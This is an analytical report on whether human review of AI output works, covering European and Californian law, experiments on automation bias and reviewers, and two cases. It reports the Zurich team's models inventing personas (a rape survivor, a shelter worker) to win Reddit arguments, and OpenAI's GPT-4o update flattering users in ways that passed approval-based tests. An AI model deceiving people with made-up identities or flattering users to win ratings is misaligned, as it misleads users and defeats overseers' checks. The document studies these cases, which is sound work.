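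A supporter who posts a false claim about the tax bill can fairly be asked to answer for it, as the nurse can for a single text, because she chose freely to post it. But readers are also misled when thousands of people following one instruction seem to be acting independently. The supporter may know little about this coordination, and only the organiser can explain the campaign.

### When the advice is the act

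When software advises a nurse, the nurse can review the advice before it affects the patient. Nobody plays that role when a chatbot tells a user not to bother with a vaccination. The chatbot is formally decision support, because the user makes the final decision, but the user is also the person human review is supposed to protect. If the user counts as the human decision-maker, then all persuasion is only advice, including propaganda.

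Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, separates systems that make decisions about people from systems that influence the decisions people make for themselves. He starts with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's example of a cafeteria, which can get more people to eat healthy food by putting it at eye level. Online, the options can be arranged differently for each person and can change between visits. Susser calls such arrangements "adaptive choice architectures". They use what the system has learned about each person to determine which options that person sees and how those options look.

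He argues that this influence is usually hidden, because people who are used to a technology focus on what they are doing with it and stop noticing the technology itself. In one of his examples, the Garmin Connect fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual and offered "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The user was free to ignore it, but could not easily tell that it was an advertisement or why it had appeared that day.

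A chatbot's user at least knows that something is giving advice, but not the purpose behind the advice or what the chatbot would have told someone else. Susser wants companies to disclose the purpose of such systems and how they work, and to interrupt the smooth running of an app when users need to notice its influence. He would also require designers to build systems that "beyond any doubt advance users' interests". A vaccination campaign might fail that test, since some of its benefit goes to people other than those vaccinated, but the test suits a health chatbot that people consult for their own sake.

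Advising and acting can still be partly told apart. If a chatbot can cancel a user's appointment itself, she loses a chance to reconsider, which a rule requiring her confirmation would restore. Confirmation can't give her the same chance before a claim affects her beliefs, because she would have to read the claim to decide whether to let it influence her. Good reasons and links to evidence help her judge the claim, but they are also part of the persuasion.

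### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to exempt any system that passes its result to a human.

The EU's Court of Justice made it much harder to avoid responsibility by claiming only to advise in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the details secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave her unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe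 her one because it had not made an automated decision, and the lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that the disputed condition was whether a score could count as a decision. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that only supply scores, and treats the article as a general prohibition that individuals do not have to invoke.

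The test in the ruling is how much the human relies on the system, but the ruling sets no percentage. If the agency's nurses accepted nearly every recommendation, the recommendation would count as the decision under the same reasoning. But Article 22 probably still would not apply, because choosing between two vaccination texts has no legal effect and will rarely affect anyone as seriously as losing a loan.

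The EU's AI Act also uses degrees of influence. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Act's high-risk list can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of decision-making. To qualify, it must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
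- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never qualify. A company that sold credit scores like SCHUFA's could therefore not describe them as mere preparation.

The second exemption fits persuasion badly. The Act's recitals give the example of software that improves the language of a document someone has already drafted. Such editing is a minor change to an office report, but a political leaflet may persuade mainly through its wording. A provider could argue that a human wrote the leaflet and the software only polished it. That argument would fail if the software profiled voters to write a version for each of them.

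The high-risk list has a separate entry for elections, covering AI systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. The entry excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools that organise or optimise a campaign's administration or logistics. Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these rules do not apply until December 2027.

This line depends on who sees the output. A chatbot that argues with voters clearly falls inside it, and software that plans a canvasser's route clearly falls outside. The case is less clear when a strategist learns from a system that older men in one town respond to fear of crime, then writes the advertisement himself. Voters never see the system's output, but it may have influenced them more than a clumsy chatbot would. The provider could claim the exclusion, and a regulator could answer that choosing whom to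 frighten is not a logistical task. Cyborg propaganda is also uncertain, because voters read the system's words but an organiser might argue that they are exposed only to a supporter's post.

The Act's disclosure rules make human approval even more important. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose that AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Kunst and colleagues point out that this duty does not apply after human editorial review, and fear that light checking will be enough to avoid it. The exemption also requires a person or organisation to hold editorial responsibility for the publication. This could be a fair exchange, since whoever avoids labelling the text must accept responsibility for it. But in cyborg propaganda, the organiser might try to pass that responsibility to each supporter.

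### California's definition of human involvement

California's rules on automated decision-making say more about what the human has to do. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. As quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rules count a human as involved only if the reviewer:

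- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

A manager who clicked "approve" without reading would fail this test, but the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could pass it. She understands the investigation, analyses its result and can acquit, yet she convicts 60% of defendants. The definition guards more against inattentive reviewers than against advisers who control what an attentive reviewer sees.

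The rules also apply only to "significant decisions" in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care, which do not include advertising. An earlier draft would have required businesses to assess the risks of profiling people for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on people's past behaviour. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) records that the agency removed this requirement and its definition of behavioural advertising. The agency also removed wording about evaluating the need for human involvement.

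StateScoop, an American news site, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups had urged the agency not to overregulate AI, and attributes the deletion of the term "artificial intelligence" to that pressure. Businesses that sell or share personal data must still assess the risks, so some advertising remains under scrutiny. The change matters most for companies that profile people with data they collected themselves, as social media platforms can.

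According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Businesses will then have to consider human involvement when software helps to refuse someone a job, but not when it chooses which political advertisement someone sees.

### A better test than advising or acting

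In persuasion, advising and acting differ mostly in degree, whereas recommending a bank transfer is clearly different from making one. A recommendation can have almost no effect on a decision or almost completely determine it, depending on what the person deciding knows and will refuse to do. When an algorithm's output is a message to the person being persuaded, giving the advice is also the act of persuading.

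Three other questions could help identify who should be held accountable: who sets the goal, who can stop the system, and who sees the output. The table applies them to the examples.

| Example | Who sets the goal | Who can stop it | Who sees the output before it can persuade anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse approving texts | The agency, or a supplier paid per booking | The agency; the nurse can stop single texts | The nurse |
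| Political advertisement on Facebook | The campaign, and Meta through its measure of relevance | Either of them | The campaign sees the words but not the final audience |
| Cyborg propaganda | The organiser | The organiser; supporters can withhold their own posts | Each supporter, who sees one post |
| Health chatbot | The company that trains or deploys it | The company; a user can only stop using it | Usually nobody |

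Asking who sees the output helps an organisation decide where to put a reviewer, but it is a poor guide to who should be held accountable. It points to the nurse and the supporter, who have the least influence over the whole campaign. It also misses systems that work behind the scenes, and the election category may miss them too.

The power to stop a system is a more useful basis for assigning accountability, particularly for effects that nobody intended, because whoever has it must defend letting a known harm continue. But several organisations may have this power without having shaped the campaign. A phone company, for example, could block the texts, though it would be odd to expect it to explain why so many of them were frightening.

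Asking who set the goal works best. It identifies the prosecutor who designed the investigation, the supplier who wanted bookings and the organiser behind thousands of posts, even though someone else made the final decision in each case. The goal must mean what the system was built to increase, since a company may say it wants to inform people while training its chatbot to win high ratings.

The organiser of a cyborg campaign may hide, so Kunst and colleagues want the law to treat companies that coordinate such campaigns like American political action committees, which must disclose where their money comes from. Inside a company, an investigator would need a dated record of what the system was told to maximise and who approved that goal, because people may describe the goal differently after something goes wrong.

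## Do human reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes?

A reviewer who overrides a recommendation may correct a mistake or introduce one. Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. When a system is usually right, its reviewer has many more chances to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

### Counting corrections and spoiled answers

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong ones and 8% of the right ones. With these invented figures, the results are:

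| | 900 right recommendations | 100 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 828 stay right | 60 stay wrong |
| Reviewer overrides | 72 become wrong | 40 become right |

The reviewer corrects 40 errors and adds 72, so the total rises from 100 to 132. The 72 counts every override of a right recommendation as an error, so it is too high if several answers would do. The 40 is also too high if she sometimes replaces one mistake with another, because it counts every override of a wrong recommendation as a correction.

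Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones she overrides, and s the share of right ones she overrides. On the same assumptions, review reduces errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × s, which is the same as p > s / (c + s).

For this reviewer the threshold is 0.08 / 0.48, or about 17%, so she would reduce errors if the system were worse. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she would correct 120 and spoil 56, and errors would fall from 300 to 236. With only 100 wrong, she would have to spoil less than 4.4% of the right ones to reduce errors.

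The count gives every error equal weight. If each wrong recommendation she let through did three times as much harm as each correct one she spoiled, the total harm would fall from 300 units to 252, even though there were more errors. An organisation can reasonably accept more errors in return for less harm, but it has to decide which errors matter most.

The reviewer in the example overrides about 11% of all recommendations. Someone who overrode the same number at random would correct about 11 errors, make about 101 correct answers wrong and leave 190 errors uncorrected. The Dutch data-protection authority asks organisations to monitor the override rate, which can reveal a reviewer who never disagrees with the software but cannot show whether overrides help. For that, the organisation needs a sample of cases in which it knows the right answer.

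### Reviewing a system that is better than the reviewer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

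The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a team that ran the same experiment on different tasks, using an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% when they made the final decision with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

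Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which seems a likely explanation. If the law requires a person to decide, AI advice usually leads to better decisions than the person would make alone. But if the software could decide by itself, adding a reviewer so that someone can answer for the decisions may make them worse.

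The experiments in that analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some of them with one of 13 language models. Expert graders marked the work out of seven. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. People with AI scored about the same whichever model they used, although the best models scored above 6 when they did the tasks alone.

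Merali concludes that people improved the weaker models' work and degraded the strongest models' work. The claim about the strongest models needs some caution because participants worked with a chatbot and weren't given a finished answer to check. Some may never have seen the answer that would have earned a 6. The trial shows that people can fail to benefit from a better model, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers spoil good work.

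### Automation bias

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that much of the early research concerned pilots in highly automated cockpits. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

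Recent hiring experiments show how closely people can follow a biased system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 Americans four minutes to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was unqualified, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Participants therefore had to favour one group in each choice. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, they favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates.

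The researchers then simulated biased AI recommendations. In the severe version, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. Participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. A moderate version copied the bias the researchers had measured in real language models. For high-status jobs, that AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. An exploratory analysis suggested that the recommendations swayed even people who rated them as poor.

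These participants were online survey workers, not recruiters. Because the candidates were equally good, no single choice to follow the AI was a mistake. The discrimination appeared only across many choices, just as a nurse who saw only her own patients could not have noticed the health agency's 93%. The study is strong evidence that people who check cases one at a time can pass on a system's bias, but weaker evidence that they would choose a worse candidate because a system told them to.

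Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise wrongly marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, then asked each teacher what mark the exercise deserved.

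When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague chose marks about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. The AI label widened that gap by about 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too generous, the gap was nearly two points and the label made no clear difference. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, but by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. They gave those ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings are not proof of why they chose it.

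The AI label therefore explains only a small part of the teachers' failure. The original mark was three points wrong, and the teachers left nearly half of that error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. Psychologists call this anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees, and replacing the AI with a human adviser would not remove it. However, the teachers were responding to a survey and might have taken more care over a real student's mark.

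### Choosing which advice to follow

Reviewers can also reject much of a system's advice without correcting its faults. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers would prevent discrimination. It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

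The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both kinds equally often. Those who decided without AI favoured women and Germans, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

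Yet these professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Despite the frequent overrides, the generic AI still shifted their choices towards discrimination.

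The experiment also shows that an accurate recommendation can be unfair. The generic AI predicted performance well partly because it used gender and nationality, so a reviewer whose pay depended on performance had a reason to accept its discriminatory recommendations. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

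Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Experiments on public-sector decisions have found similar selectivity. In one, people judging a teacher's performance saw a prediction that contradicted their other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In another, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

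That second pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants who took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made officials more alert to such bias. If so, people's tendency to rely on algorithms selectively can change.

Reviewers also accept different kinds of error in different settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. The AI label in the Greek experiment worked in the opposite direction, protecting only harsh marks. An organisation therefore cannot assume its reviewers will err on the side of caution, and has to check which mistakes they let through.

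### Child-welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records on the child and the adults involved. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

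Officials later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff had changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Review can help only if people override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, as these staff did.

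The staff had information that the participants in the hiring experiment lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises the research and emphasises that staff could see the correct history in the data system even when the tool had miscalculated it. Similarly, the nurse's review was valuable because she knew her patient, including that the patient's husband had died, and more time spent studying the software's recommendation would not have replaced that knowledge.

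The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and the researchers could not assign errors at random. Staff followed wrong scores less often, but this does not show that they caught most of them. Still, because these were professionals making real decisions that affected children, the study is a better guide to how experienced staff behave than a short online task.

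### Whether oversight rules protect flawed tools

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring oversight can do harm. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. A rule that requires human oversight nevertheless reassures officials and the public that the risks are under control.
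3. Government agencies can therefore adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise face more scrutiny.
4. When harm follows, the rule helps the agency to avoid accountability for having chosen the tool.

Green argues that a useless reviewer can do more harm than wasting money, because the promise of review can lead an agency to use software it should have rejected. Suppose the health agency's director doubted whether to let a language model write to patients, but dropped those doubts because a nurse would approve each text. If the nurse then caught only a few of the false statements, patients would have been safer if nobody had promised a review.

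The experiments on hiring and grading support the first premise, but the Allegheny study shows that it does not always hold. The argument still works with a weaker premise. An agency that has never measured its reviewers' performance cannot know whether they resemble the Allegheny staff or the people judging hotel reviews, so it has no basis for reassuring anyone. The later steps concern how officials and the public behave, which experiments on reviewers do not test. Testing those steps would require comparing the tools that agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule.

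Green allows that oversight might be a good compromise if it worked, so the most direct reply is that researchers have mostly studied bad forms of review and that better ones are possible. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make a version of this reply to the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment lasted one session, gave participants about 30 cases and no practice, and never told them whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

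Reviewers can learn where a system fails as they gain experience with it, so short experiments may make review look worse than it is. But a better design could answer Green's objection only if the agency used it. The loophole would stay open if a rule let agencies count any human approval as oversight, but a rule could narrow it by requiring them to show, on cases with known answers, that their reviewers correct more harm than they cause.

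### Changes to the review process

The evidence is mixed on whether making a system easier to override improves human review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on their greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

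The extra step made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people without the extra step, and this small advantage disappeared in an analysis that accounted for age, attitudes and other factors.

Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven figures, four of which had planted errors, so anyone who accepted everything would have scored only 43%. Review was bound to look useful with such a poor system. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, people who rejected figures more freely would have had far more correct ones to reject by mistake. Easy overrides therefore suit a system that is unreliable or makes dangerous errors, but with a reliable system, a small obstacle to overriding it might even help.

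Participants' knowledge made a larger difference than convenience. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One figure was correct for a technical reason that few of them knew, and 79% rejected it. Managers may improve review more by choosing people who understand the subject than by redesigning the button.

Other changes have had varied results:

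- **Incentives.** Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance of a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference, though the sum was small and few could win it. In the Yale trial, work that scored 5 or more doubled a participant's pay from $15 to $30, yet the average with AI stayed at 4.34. That trial had no group without the bonus, so it cannot show what the money achieved.
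- **Warnings.** In three experiments with a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings about the AI's errors and biases made people less likely to adopt those biases. But warnings are not always enough, since the generic AI in the European Commission experiment swayed professionals who had been told of the danger.
- **Bias tests.** Some participants in the hiring experiment took a test of unconscious racial associations before they chose candidates. They seemed up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.
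- **Feedback.** Berger and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to do better in studies that told participants the right answer after each case, mainly where participants also saw explanations. The evidence is tentative, because no experiment compared feedback with no feedback directly.
- **Dividing the work.** Three experiments in the meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task. The combination beat the better of the two by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the gain could be due to chance.

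Feedback may be harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. An employer can see how the people it hired perform but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. A reviewer who turns down good candidates may therefore never learn of her mistakes, and may grow more confident in them.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation might reduce anchoring. The Greek teachers, for example, would have worked out a mark before seeing the 5. None of the experiments on hiring, grading or emissions figures compared this method with ordinary review, so they cannot show how much it would help. It would also take longer, because reviewers would have to judge every case themselves.

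Evidence on workload is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on decision aids. In the emissions study, people who spent longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and the researchers did not assign the amount of time at random. Experienced professionals also take shortcuts when checking everything would take too long. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used AI agents. Some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers also set limits and planned the work with the agent beforehand, which left less for the final review to catch.

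De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they expected to justify their decisions to others, which supports making reviewers answer for their decisions. A nurse who knows that a committee may question her approvals has a reason to check them properly. But expecting questions doesn't give her information she lacks, and it might lead her to override the algorithm whenever she feels unsure, which would make her reject more correct recommendations.

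### Where researchers can define a mistake

Most of this evidence comes from hiring, grading, welfare and medicine, where researchers can usually define an error before measuring how many errors reviewers catch. The Greek teachers had a list of correct answers, specialists had checked the emissions figures, and the Allegheny researchers could recalculate the scores. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise much of the experimental research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks, which leave out work such as setting limits in advance. Reviewers in these tasks also don't have to decide what counts as an error, which may be the hardest part of reviewing a persuasive message.

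## Does review work when the output is a persuasive message?

A reviewer can mark a false claim in a message as an error, but other objections are matters of judgement. One nurse might reject the health agency's frightening text for anyone over eighty, while another might think that age group most needs to read it. Until the agency decides which nurse is right, it cannot count the mistakes either one corrects or introduces, so it cannot tell whether their review helps.

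Some harms also don't appear in the words of any single message. The main problem with ProPublica's test advertisement on Facebook, for example, was the list of audiences the software had offered.

A persuasive message may also persuade the person reviewing it. Software that selects messages for how well they persuade will tend to show its reviewer convincing ones, including some that are wrong. A radiologist checking a scan doesn't have this problem, because nobody has optimised the scan to persuade anyone.

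### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The team's draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how its software produced each comment:

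1. A model discarded posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.
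3. For the personalised condition, another model made those guesses from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
4. The models wrote 16 draft replies.
5. A further model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

The draft report also states that a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted, but its diagram of the process doesn't include this review.

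The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478, after dropping those that somebody later deleted. The results were:

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personal guesses made no clear difference, since the top two intervals are almost the same. The gap between AI and human users is large, but the team lost 55% of its posts to deletion, and the rates could be skewed if people who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts. A delta also records what someone was willing to say in public that day, which may not last.

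### What the Zurich reviewers let through

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the experiment's more than 1,700 comments, including three written as invented people. One was a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another wrote "as a Black man" and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

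The researchers told the forum's moderators that they had checked each comment "to ensure they were not harmful", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. A check like that might catch an insult or dangerous advice, but the comment about statutory rape contained neither. It was calm and sympathetic to female victims, and someone who believed it would have found little to object to, but it was objectionable because a model had made it up to win an argument.

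The reviewers knew that a model had written every word, so they could have seen that the lives it described were invented. They also had time to check, since 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day. They may have overlooked the invented lives or decided that these were acceptable. A written rule against inventing people would have settled the matter beforehand, and anyone on the team could have applied it.

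Reading the comments would not have revealed other problems. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions for guessing personal details told the model that users had "provided informed consent" and agreed to donate their data. Users had done neither, and a reviewer could discover the false claim only by reading the instructions. The experiment may also have damaged the forum as a whole, a harm that no single comment would reveal. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans.

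According to the draft report, none of the users ever suggested that AI had written the comments, so they did not act as a safeguard. Reddit may have done better, since it told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

### Who answered for the Zurich comments

The researchers apologised, promised not to publish their results and stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reported that the team had not followed its ethics committee's recommendations. The committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey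 the platform's rules. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own project.

Outsiders struggled to find out whom to ask. The university refused to name the researchers or their department, and the researchers referred questions back to the university. A data-protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she could not yet say whom to investigate because she did not know whether the university, its faculty or individual researchers had conducted the work. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" that the ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones, which would mean that the commission had not reviewed the experiment as it was carried out.

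The person who approved the comment about statutory rape seems the obvious person to question about it, but none of these responses identified that person or explained the decision. So although a human approved every comment, the people the team had deceived had no one to question.

The team used the review to defend itself. According to *AI bots broke Reddit rules in controversial persuasion test*, a web article that draws on 404 Media's reporting, the researchers argued that human checks provided enough oversight to comply with the forum's ban on bots. But in their message to the moderators, they had admitted breaking its rule against AI-generated comments. The case fits well with Green's worry that a promise of oversight can excuse a system people would otherwise reject.

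### OpenAI's flattering update

When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, some reviewers noticed something was wrong. The company had published five major updates to the model in the previous year and had a routine for checking them. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Expert staff held long conversations, informally called "vibe checks", with each new version. Safety tests covered dangerous requests, and a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users.

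The uneasy experts did not specifically report flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company trusted the favourable figures over the experts' vague concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test figures were a poor check because they resembled part of what OpenAI had trained the model to achieve. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, including the new use of users' ratings, weakened the main training signal that had been limiting flattery. The A/B test then measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage among the people the model was flattering. A model that has learned to please people will tend to score well on such a test.

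It probably mattered too that single messages are hard to judge. An encouraging reply to a nervous user can be kind, and a tester would need to read many conversations to see that the model encouraged nearly everyone, whatever they proposed. Similarly, engineers had tested each component of the update separately, and each had looked beneficial.

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes:

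- It would approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for flattery.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

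The first change matters most for accountability, because somebody now has to approve the model's behaviour and could later have to defend that decision. But OpenAI made these commitments to itself and can revise them. No outside body required it to explain its mistake, so on Bovens's definition it was volunteering information. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and none of them could have made the company explain why it had set aside the testers' doubts.

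### When the message changes the reviewer's mind

The best evidence that a text can influence the person checking it comes from experiments on writing with AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested text as they typed and was set to argue for one side. The assistant's opinion affected what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

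*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the newest replication, two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people in total. In the first, some participants wrote about standardised tests in schools with an assistant that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too.

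That last result is the most troubling for human review. These writers were influenced even by text they rejected, and a reviewer who rejects a message has also read it and thought about it.

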